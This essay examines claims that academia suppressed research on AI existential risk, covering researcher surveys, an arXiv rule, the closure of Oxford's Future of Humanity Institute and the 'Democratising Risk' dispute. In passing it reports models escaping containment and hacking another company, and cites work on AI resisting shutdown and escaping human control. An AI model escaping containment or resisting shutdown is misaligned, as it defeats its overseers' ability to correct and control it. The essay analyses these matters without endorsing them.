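Academic publishers published speculation about superintelligence long before anyone could test it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the series *Advances in Computers* (*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). He thought it would be enormously useful provided people could control it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, who then ran an institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which made the danger widely known.

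In the 2010s, prominent people often dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker said the way to avoid the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer was not to build one. Both replies were brief, but they addressed the argument, and neither man was blocking anyone's paper. By 2023, Schmidt thought AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

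Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would foresee attempts to switch it off. This is true almost by definition, since they define superintelligence as outperforming people at everything, including planning and persuasion. The definition leaves open whether anyone could build one, which many sceptics doubt.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide the best count of the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for English-language articles on existential risk and AI. They found 233 records, removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only in passing, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. These show that referees regularly approve papers on whether AI could escape human control, though not all of the 81 predict disaster.

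The reviewers found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" in the papers, along with speculative calculations of tipping points and little interest in politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Some papers assumed that a dangerous AI would be conscious, and one stipulated that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. If the reviewers are right, journals have been too lenient with papers on extinction, which is the opposite of what funnyfranco alleges.

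The three reviewers' verdict should be discounted somewhat. The argument from instrumental convergence does not require a machine to be conscious, so the papers they mock on this point are not the best ones arguing for existential risk. They also do boundary work by calling prominent advocates "alarmist" and grouping the academics Bostrom and Toby Ord with Silicon Valley investors. But they did read the papers, and at least two reviewers assessed each one in the final sample.

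Swoboda and colleagues complain of the opposite bias. They say that scholars have developed the case for existential risk at length, while the case against it appears mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. They name a paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one of the few exceptions. They are giving an impression rather than a count, and one of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Still, their account gives some reason to doubt that academics exclude only pessimists.

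The most prestigious journals have published both views. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday distracts from harms that AI is already causing. In 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which 25 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most honoured in the field, warned that AI could endanger civilisation. The paper also says that "there is a responsible path", so it fits funnyfranco's description of pessimism that always leaves room for hope. This does not show that *Science* required the hope, since people who recommend policies generally believe those policies could help.

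A 2025 arXiv rule could disadvantage pessimists about AI, although it does not mention them. arXiv is an online archive where computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. That October, it announced that its computer-science section would take review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. arXiv explained that language models had made such papers quick to write and that its moderators were struggling with the number of submissions.

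arXiv's stated reason for the rule is the volume of submissions, and the rule covers optimistic and pessimistic position papers alike. In practice it burdens anyone whose case rests on argument alone, as the case for extinction largely does, and it most affects outsiders without a conference acceptance. The rule would become suppression if moderators waived it for welcome opinions, but there is no sign that they do. Papers on extinction, such as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, still appear on arXiv. Some leading machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS, have also opened tracks for position papers.

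### What AI researchers say when asked

Published papers can't show what researchers believe but leave out. Surveys can, up to a point, although the answers depend heavily on the question.

A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. About 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype.

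The UCL result is a weaker corrective than it sounds. A further 4 per cent of answers concerned the alignment or control of AI, 2 per cent concerned advanced AI, and 1 per cent concerned the loss of human agency. Together with existential risk, these come to about 10 per cent at most, roughly level with malicious use. The question also asked only for the main worry, and someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity may well worry more about fraud that is happening now. The result is still some evidence about universities, because existential risk came up about as often among academics as among researchers in industry. If raising the idea harmed academic careers more than industrial ones, we might expect academics to raise it less.

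AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, instead asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They were among the 2,778 authors whose forecasts appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

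AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the results. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

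These answers are strong evidence against the idea that only cranks take extinction seriously. They are also evidence against the idea that it is inevitable. The median respondent puts the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower. The respondents also disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field has no consensus for outsiders to defer to.

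Some researchers object to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funders to pay for studies of each risk. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

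Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether researchers are worried, and that she had written at length about the arguments against extinction. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts blames some of the criticism on its own terse account of the 2022 survey.

Dietterich is right that the figures are not measurements of risk. In the latest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, their date was 2098. People with settled views would not give answers 56 years apart to such similar questions. But this instability does not show whether the extinction figures are too high or too low.

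It is also unclear how the low response rate affects the survey results. People who are frightened of AI may be more willing to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may overrepresent optimists about the technology. The sample probably underrepresents employees of the leading AI companies, since they now publish less. Selection can have a large effect. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the speakers began.

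Field asked 111 people, two thirds of them academics, about their reasons. He had emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and added safety researchers from a fellowship that also funded his study. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42 per cent thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. Respondents could evidently agree with the first statement without being very worried about the risks themselves.

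Sixty-three per cent of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think people overstate the risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that scepticism comes partly from ignorance of the arguments, which would be neglect rather than suppression. But the cause could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. His own experiment also gives his explanation little support, because participants' opinions barely moved after they read short texts, some of which warned about AI.

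None of these results shows that researchers are hiding their views out of fear. If half the researchers who publish at the top venues see at least a 10 per cent risk and few of their papers mention it, some may be censoring themselves. But someone writing a paper about image recognition, for example, has little reason to discuss extinction.

### The sceptics' reasons

The simplest explanation for academic resistance is that the evidence is weak. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that this separates them from religious arguments. A forecast of extinction within ten years is falsifiable in principle, but only after the ten years have passed.

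One suggestion is that an AI might kill everyone with an engineered virus. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making one to assembling Lego without instructions, and said that a single step at the wrong temperature or in the wrong order ruins the result. He said that if this were easy, drug design would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into making the virus. The person could do the physical work for the system, but would still face the difficulties Xing describes.

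In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The incident showed that AI systems can act dangerously against their developers' wishes, which is an earlier step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. It is much weaker evidence on whether they could kill everyone.

Koçak and colleagues' analysis suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about such steps. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mostly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a leading neural-network researcher who puts the risk below 1 per cent, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do.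 They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. This doesn't fit funnyfranco's description of people who see that the logic is sound but avoid the conclusion. However, podcast guests are unusually willing to talk, and the analysis covers the reasons they gave, which may not be their real ones.

Other sceptics object to the effects of discussing extinction. Bareis and colleagues want researchers and regulators to turn from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies use AI now, citing monopoly power and the policing of vulnerable groups. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, sees the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing in AI.

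Swoboda and colleagues tested the argument that concern about existential risk distracts from AI's present harms and found little support for it. California's governor, for example, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI but signed several on present problems such as deepfakes. Individuals also worry about both. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 per cent of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. But most of this evidence concerns legislation and public attention. A grant panel has a fixed budget, so money it spends on superintelligence cannot also go to research on biased hiring software, though nobody has shown how large that trade-off is.

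A referee who rejects a paper because its evidence is weak is judging it on its merits, but rejecting a sound paper because it might distract the public would be censorship by Clark and colleagues' definition. The distraction argument could therefore lead a well-meaning referee to suppress sound research, though its supporters have mostly used it to criticise such work in public, which is part of ordinary debate.

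### The claim enters the mainstream

The claim quickly gained public acceptance after 2022. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September. By November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) could open by describing the question as part of mainstream scientific debate. The study asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question, and their answers agreed with the human median. This agreement adds little, because the models learned from what people had written.

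*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) takes up Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An intelligence explosion is not the same as extinction, but it is the step in the usual argument for extinction risk that sceptics once found most fanciful. Academics at Toronto, Berkeley, Cambridge and Oxford evidently did not think that co-writing the paper would end their careers.

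The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. All of them warned that extinction or loss of control might happen. Even Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Scripps News only that extinction was the most likely outcome.

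The best evidence of self-censorship comes from these companies, not universities. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and that it was just "public-facing now". The Irish Times, which carried a *New York Times* report based on interviews with a dozen AI company employees, also quotes Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who said people had long kept quiet because they were scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Leahy wants AI regulated, which gives him a motive to believe in a silent majority, but the employees' messages support him. Some of them joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, so the silence was far from complete by then.

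Researchers agree that the danger is real but not on what to do about it. In the December 2024 survey, 34 per cent of researchers preferred slower progress over the next five years, 34 per cent faster progress and 29 per cent the current pace. Sandle (2026) reported that November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

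## The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Several of the people who made human extinction an academic subject worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small institute at the University of Oxford. Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there, and his colleagues Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg co-wrote a paper arguing that a collider's safety report may itself be wrong. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, just as the risks it studied were entering mainstream debate. The university has said very little about the closure. Former staff blame the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, and many of them think someone deliberately tried to stifle it.

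### From three researchers to forty staff

FHI began in 2005 with enough money for three years. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) traces this money to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest donation at the time. Bostrom used a small part of it to hire three researchers, and he wanted to keep them free from teaching and other academic duties.

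One of the three, Sandberg, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that a shortage of money kept the early institute fairly conventional. It had to do work that other academics would recognise, some of it on less relevant topics that brought in funding, and it produced 40 journal papers in under two years.

FHI's central conclusion was that humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its prospects, and that its own technology is more likely to cause this than nature is. The claim about natural risk rests on evidence. In 2019 Ord and two colleagues used the fossil record to estimate an upper limit for it. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years. If nature had a one-in-10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, their chance of lasting this long would be 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so the real risk is probably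 much lower. FHI's case that superintelligence and engineered pathogens are more dangerous relied much more on argument.

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and large grants followed. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, which was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. It no longer had to seek grants for unrelated topics, and its researchers felt less pressure to publish in journals.

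### How Oxford wound the institute down

In 2020 FHI had to stop hiring and raising money. Sandberg says the faculty imposed this freeze, while Ough says the university did. The timing shocked the staff, although many had listed administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze, when they brainstormed threats to the institute in 2019.

FHI's short contracts made the freeze more damaging. Bostrom hired people for two or three years, because Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone, and offered extensions to only about 30 per cent. Once he could not replace the people who left, the institute shrank without dismissals. Much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Donors also offered to pay for an expansion of FHI's COVID-19 forecasts, but the university found the grant too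 difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. In March 2024, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, a researcher there, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

Sandberg calls the final years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper *Cherwell*.

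A university spokesperson told Cherwell that Oxford had taken a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had privately given a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted this account.

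Sandberg's report partly supports this reason, since he too blames the unspent grant on the faculty's limited capacity to hire. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it. Bostrom describes the faculty as waiting for a teacher of ancient philosophy to retire and then looking for another. Administrators used to that pace might well have struggled with dozens of short contracts for people who were mostly not philosophers.

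Limited capacity does not explain why FHI failed to move elsewhere, since a philosophy faculty that merely lacked administrators should have been glad to hand it over. Senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university. Staff suspected that the philosophy faculty sabotaged the move to physics, which would be good evidence of hostility if true, but Ough reports only their suspicion. Staff were also reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued its name.

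### What might have caused the freeze

Former insiders provide much of the evidence that FHI brought trouble on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier article by Ough, adds that FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Nobody would close an institute over one such trivial offence, but dealing with them for years could wear down administrators' goodwill.

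Sandberg also admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and that it made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. His report otherwise takes FHI's side, so this admission deserves more weight than his complaints.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, made a similar criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thinks set FHI back by about a year. The freeze was already in force by then, so the letter cannot have caused it.

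The two institutions also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A faculty may reasonably expect refereed papers from an institute that carries its name, and FHI had shown in its early years that it could write them. Sandberg argues that a subject without settled methods needs people to work on it before it looks respectable, and that FHI existed to do this. Referees in an established field may well undervalue such work, as Martin warned. But Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar who later co-wrote a critical paper about the field with Luke Kemp, told Ough that a good part of the institute's research was low quality.

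If the faculty applied this standard to everyone, it was judging FHI on its merits, though the standard may have been too narrow. But every former staff member Ough interviewed for his article believed that measures such as the freeze were meant to throttle their work. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that later shared a building with FHI, suspected personal grudges. Most of this testimony comes from FHI's side, and none of it describes an official objecting to the claim that technology might end humanity.

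The timing doesn't suggest that FHI's conclusion caused the freeze either. Bostrom had published on existential risk before FHI existed, and Oxford housed the institute for about fifteen years before the freeze. Several staff told Ough that relations worsened in 2018, when a new chair took over the faculty. That year FHI also received its largest grant and began two programmes for young researchers, so the effect of the new chair's attitude is hard to separate from that of the extra work. The chair declined to comment.

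Some outsiders thought Oxford had a point. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter argued that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, citing its proposal for a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists routinely publish policy proposals, many of them far more controversial. The reply is a good one and suggests a test for a double standard, but nobody seems to have checked whether Oxford restricted other groups that wrote such proposals.

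### The scandals of 2022 and 2023

Two scandals damaged FHI after the freeze began. The first involved Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was planning large donations to protect humanity's long-term future. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among the many people who travelled between Oxford and his base in the Bahamas. His business collapsed that November, revealing a fraud that cheated millions of people. The collapse probably hurt FHI's reputation more than its budget, because its most important funder was Open Philanthropy.

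The second concerned Bostrom. In January 2023 he learned that Émile Torres, a former supporter of his ideas turned fierce critic, had found a racist email Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology. In the email, written when he was 23, he defended blunt language, giving as an example the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he thought was true. He also used a racial slur to show how most people would hear that claim. In his apology he called the email "disgusting" and repudiated it, but added that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups.

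Torres and other critics took both documents as evidence that longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, was a kind of eugenics. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an ally of FHI, also condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible", according to *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a *Guardian* report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

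Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties. The suspension was a response to what he had written about race, not to anything FHI had concluded about the future. It still harmed the institute, because staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI and the university would discuss that only with the suspended director.

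Bostrom asked whether the email had played any part in the closure, and the university said it had not. The denial is weak evidence, because Oxford had just cleared him and could hardly have cited the email as a reason. But a commenter in the same forum discussion gives it some support. They said they were consulted for a review of FHI's place in Oxford before the email came out, and that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". The scandals may have made FHI harder to rescue, but the freeze began two years before either one.

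### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a useful comparison. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Like FHI, it came under the Faculty of Philosophy, studied existential risk and the long-term future, and moved into Trajan House, the building that FHI shared with effective altruist charities. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, worked there.

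The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), however, wrote for academics. Its publication list contains dozens of papers in leading philosophy and economics journals. Some address the same fears as *Superintelligence*, including one in the *Philosophical Quarterly* on AI takeover and one in *Philosophical Studies* on why an advanced AI might resist attempts to shut it down. Ough calls GPI "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible".

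GPI allows roughly the reverse of Martin's double standard test, because it had a similar subject to FHI but conducted itself differently. If the faculty had wanted to stop research on extinction, or to punish links with effective altruism, it would have had as much reason to act against GPI. But GPI kept publishing while FHI was under the freeze, and it recruited a new director, the economist Eva Vivalt, from Toronto. This suggests that FHI's size, output and management mattered more than its subject.

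GPI is an imperfect comparison because it was never as famous as FHI and its conclusions were more mixed. David Thorstad, the sceptic who replied to funnyfranco, wrote some of its papers, including one against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. A faculty that disliked predictions of doom might have found GPI easier to tolerate for that reason.

GPI also closed, at the end of July 2025, and its website gives no reason. If Oxford forced it to close, its conventional papers kept it open only fifteen months longer than FHI, and hostility to the whole subject becomes a more plausible explanation. If its funders or its own staff decided to stop, the comparison still holds.

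Two other groups provide weaker comparisons. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics shared offices with FHI for years and worked with it on the ethics of human enhancement, the part of FHI's research most exposed to accusations of eugenics. Oxford kept that centre, which is now the Uehiro Oxford Institute (University of Oxford, *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*). Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI that helps people flourish. Ough assumes that the lab was meant to replace FHI with new people and more classical philosophy. Its message is more welcome than a warning of extinction, and the faculty took it on despite a shortage of administrators. But a small new lab may need far less administration than FHI did, so this is only slight evidence of a double standard.

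### What Oxford has not explained

Oxford has never said publicly why FHI had to stop hiring in 2020 or whether other research groups faced the same limits. Letters or minutes from that year could show whether officials discussed workload, rule-breaking, the quality of the research or its conclusions. Without those records, bad relations and different academic standards explain the freeze at least as well as dislike of FHI's ideas does, and more of the evidence supports those two explanations. Ord said at a farewell gathering that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to close it.

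The closure dispersed FHI's researchers but did little to stop their ideas from spreading. Former staff work at AI companies, in government and at research organisations that grew out of FHI. Ough reported in November 2024 that Ord was studying AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. The school is also part of the university, so Oxford as a whole had not turned against the subject.

Whether FHI was right about existential risk is still an open question, but other specialists think some of its forecasts look dated. Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on global catastrophes, told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than the single runaway machine Bostrom had described. Baum thought it would be harsh to call the forecast a mistake, since Bostrom made it before there was any such technology to study, and said it might still turn out to be right.

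## How existential-risk researchers treated their own critics

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at FHI, complained that senior people in her field had tried to stop her publishing a paper she had written with Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a similar institute at Cambridge. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that existential-risk research depended on the values of a small group and might make catastrophes more likely. Her complaint was awkward for the field because existential-risk researchers often feel dismissed by other academics.

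### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp called three beliefs they found throughout the field's best-known work the "techno-utopian approach". Transhumanists think enhanced or artificial successors to humans could live far better lives than ours. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, so they count it as a gain when more happy people come to exist. Strong longtermists think the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future. Cremer and Kemp did not claim every author held all three. But by their count in May 2021, the two papers in which Bostrom defined existential risk had 1,046 citations, while one of the few papers to propose another framework had 24.

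Their main objection was to Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which included both extinction and any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. On this definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would people wiped out by a nuclear war. Most people would probably not see these outcomes as comparable.

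Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is more neutral. He suggests that people should first make themselves safe and then decide together what that potential is. In the anthology version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) reply that nobody can identify the threats to a potential before deciding what it consists of. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, so their argument is strongest for outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent halt to technological progress.

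They also objected to the way the field uses expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Bostrom supposed a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives.

That is more than 10²² times the number of people alive today, so almost any sacrifice by living people would seem justified. Cremer and Kemp feared a government could use such reasoning to excuse emergency powers or mass surveillance.

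Readers who discussed the paper online pointed out that longtermists had been warning against this kind of fanaticism since 2008. John Halstead, who had written on climate change for the effective altruism movement, added that Bostrom was among the first to describe the problem in academic journals, and that the alternatives to expected value also have serious problems. Another reader doubted that the three beliefs made much practical difference. Someone might want only eight billion ordinary humans to keep living on Earth for 100,000 years, and value future people at 1 per cent of present ones. If each person lived for a century, that future would contain eight trillion people, who would still count for ten times as much as everyone alive now. This is a good reply about extinction, but it does not defend the idea that a world without new technology would be a catastrophe.

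### What they proposed instead

Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study what might kill everyone separately from which futures are good. Journalists had repeatedly misreported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction, although his definition also covers disasters that people would survive. One reader who disliked other parts of the paper found the case for this separation convincing.

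They also recommended borrowing methods from disaster research, where specialists study how vulnerable and exposed people are as well as what threatens them. They wanted citizens' assemblies to consider the field's policy recommendations, because citizens would bear the risks. Critics answered that majorities have often been wrong, for example about slavery, and that future generations cannot sit in an assembly. Cremer replied that the paper had never suggested replacing experts with citizens.

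Some of the paper's claims went further than its evidence. Cremer and Kemp argued that governments can stop a dangerous technology, and cited a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification. A reader checked their source and found that weather control had also run into serious technical obstacles, so the treaty may not have stopped it. The same reader objected to their claim that democracies make war less likely. The research Cremer and Kemp cited shows that democracies seldom fight each other, but the evidence that democracies fight fewer wars overall is weak. A referee could fairly have raised either objection regardless of the paper's conclusion.

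### Twenty-eight versions

In a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described how the paper was published. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. Many reviewers argued with them respectfully and improved the paper, but others accused them of bad intentions or a lack of rigour.

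Cremer's most serious allegation was that some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She said the same reviewers had already told her and her co-author that the field welcomed criticism and that no techno-utopian approach existed. Some were senior scholars, who said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from the movement's donors. Cremer said she did not know whether this fear was justified.

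If her account is accurate, the senior scholars tried to suppress the paper, because the funders' likely reaction has nothing to do with whether a paper is sound. But she withheld their names to protect their privacy, and she did not say what they did beyond giving this warning. One commenter asked what "tried to prevent" meant, which matters because advising a younger colleague not to publish is much milder than threatening to end her contract. The attempt also failed, since she and Kemp posted the paper online under their own names.

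The number of versions is poor evidence of obstruction, because the authors had asked for most of the criticism. Cremer also reported that reviewers who identified more with effective altruism tended to write more negative reviews. Bias could explain this, but members of a movement are also more likely to disagree with an attack on its ideas and to notice when a critic has left out their side's arguments.

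Cremer claimed that reviewers had demanded far more proof from her and Kemp's paper than the field asked of orthodox work. Her example was "differential technological development", the policy of building protective technologies before dangerous ones, which she said the field had adopted with almost no peer-reviewed research. This would be a double standard if the same reviewers had accepted that policy, but nobody has compared their comments on the paper with their comments on the policy. One of her critics asked why the paper did not give the arguments for the policy. Cremer said that answering every counterargument was an extremely high bar that the field's key texts did not meet.

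After publication, it came out that Émile Torres, whose attacks on longtermism had angered many in the movement, had written a very early draft with Kemp. A commenter called it deceptive not to have disclosed this, and asked whether it explained the hostile reception. Cremer answered that she had joined in December 2020 and thought the draft needed a complete rewrite in tone and content. She and Kemp had then parted from Torres, partly because they expected readers to dismiss anything with Torres's name on it. She said the reviewers she had complained about knew nothing of this history. If so, it can't explain how they behaved. Knowing the history would still have helped readers when she asked them to trust her account of people she would not name.

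### Why a few donors matter

Cremer and Kemp listed the field's main funders in a footnote. By 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy's database showed more than $37 million in grants for work on global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for potential risks from AI, though not all of the AI money went to research on existential risk. Open Philanthropy had also given $55 million to found a centre for security and emerging technology. Most of the other donors they named had made fortunes in technology. Elon Musk, for example, gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million and sat on CSER's advisory board.

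The footnote shows that researchers who lost Open Philanthropy's support would have had trouble replacing it. Cremer and Kemp said the footnote was not a complete survey, and it does not show what share of the field's money came from Open Philanthropy.

A donor in this position can silence people without intending to. Suppose an institute gets its whole budget from one foundation, and its director sees a 5 per cent chance that publishing a critical paper would end the grant. The director is probably wrong to worry. But the paper would mainly benefit its authors and readers, while everyone at the institute might lose their jobs, so the director may well advise against publishing. If ten donors each supplied a tenth of the budget, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of leaving, the chance of losing at least half the money would be about one in 16,000. This protection would disappear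 if the donors copied each other's decisions.

The director's belief is also hard to correct, because researchers who never publish the criticism never find out that the foundation would have tolerated it. Junior researchers depend on the director for contracts and references, so they have to take the director's fears seriously even if they don't share them.

Some members of the movement told Cremer privately that they agreed with the paper but did not want to be named. One anonymous commenter wrote that open disagreement would probably destroy their chances of a job or a grant. These people reported being afraid, which is evidence of self-censorship, whether or not any donor would have punished them.

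### What the funders and other critics replied

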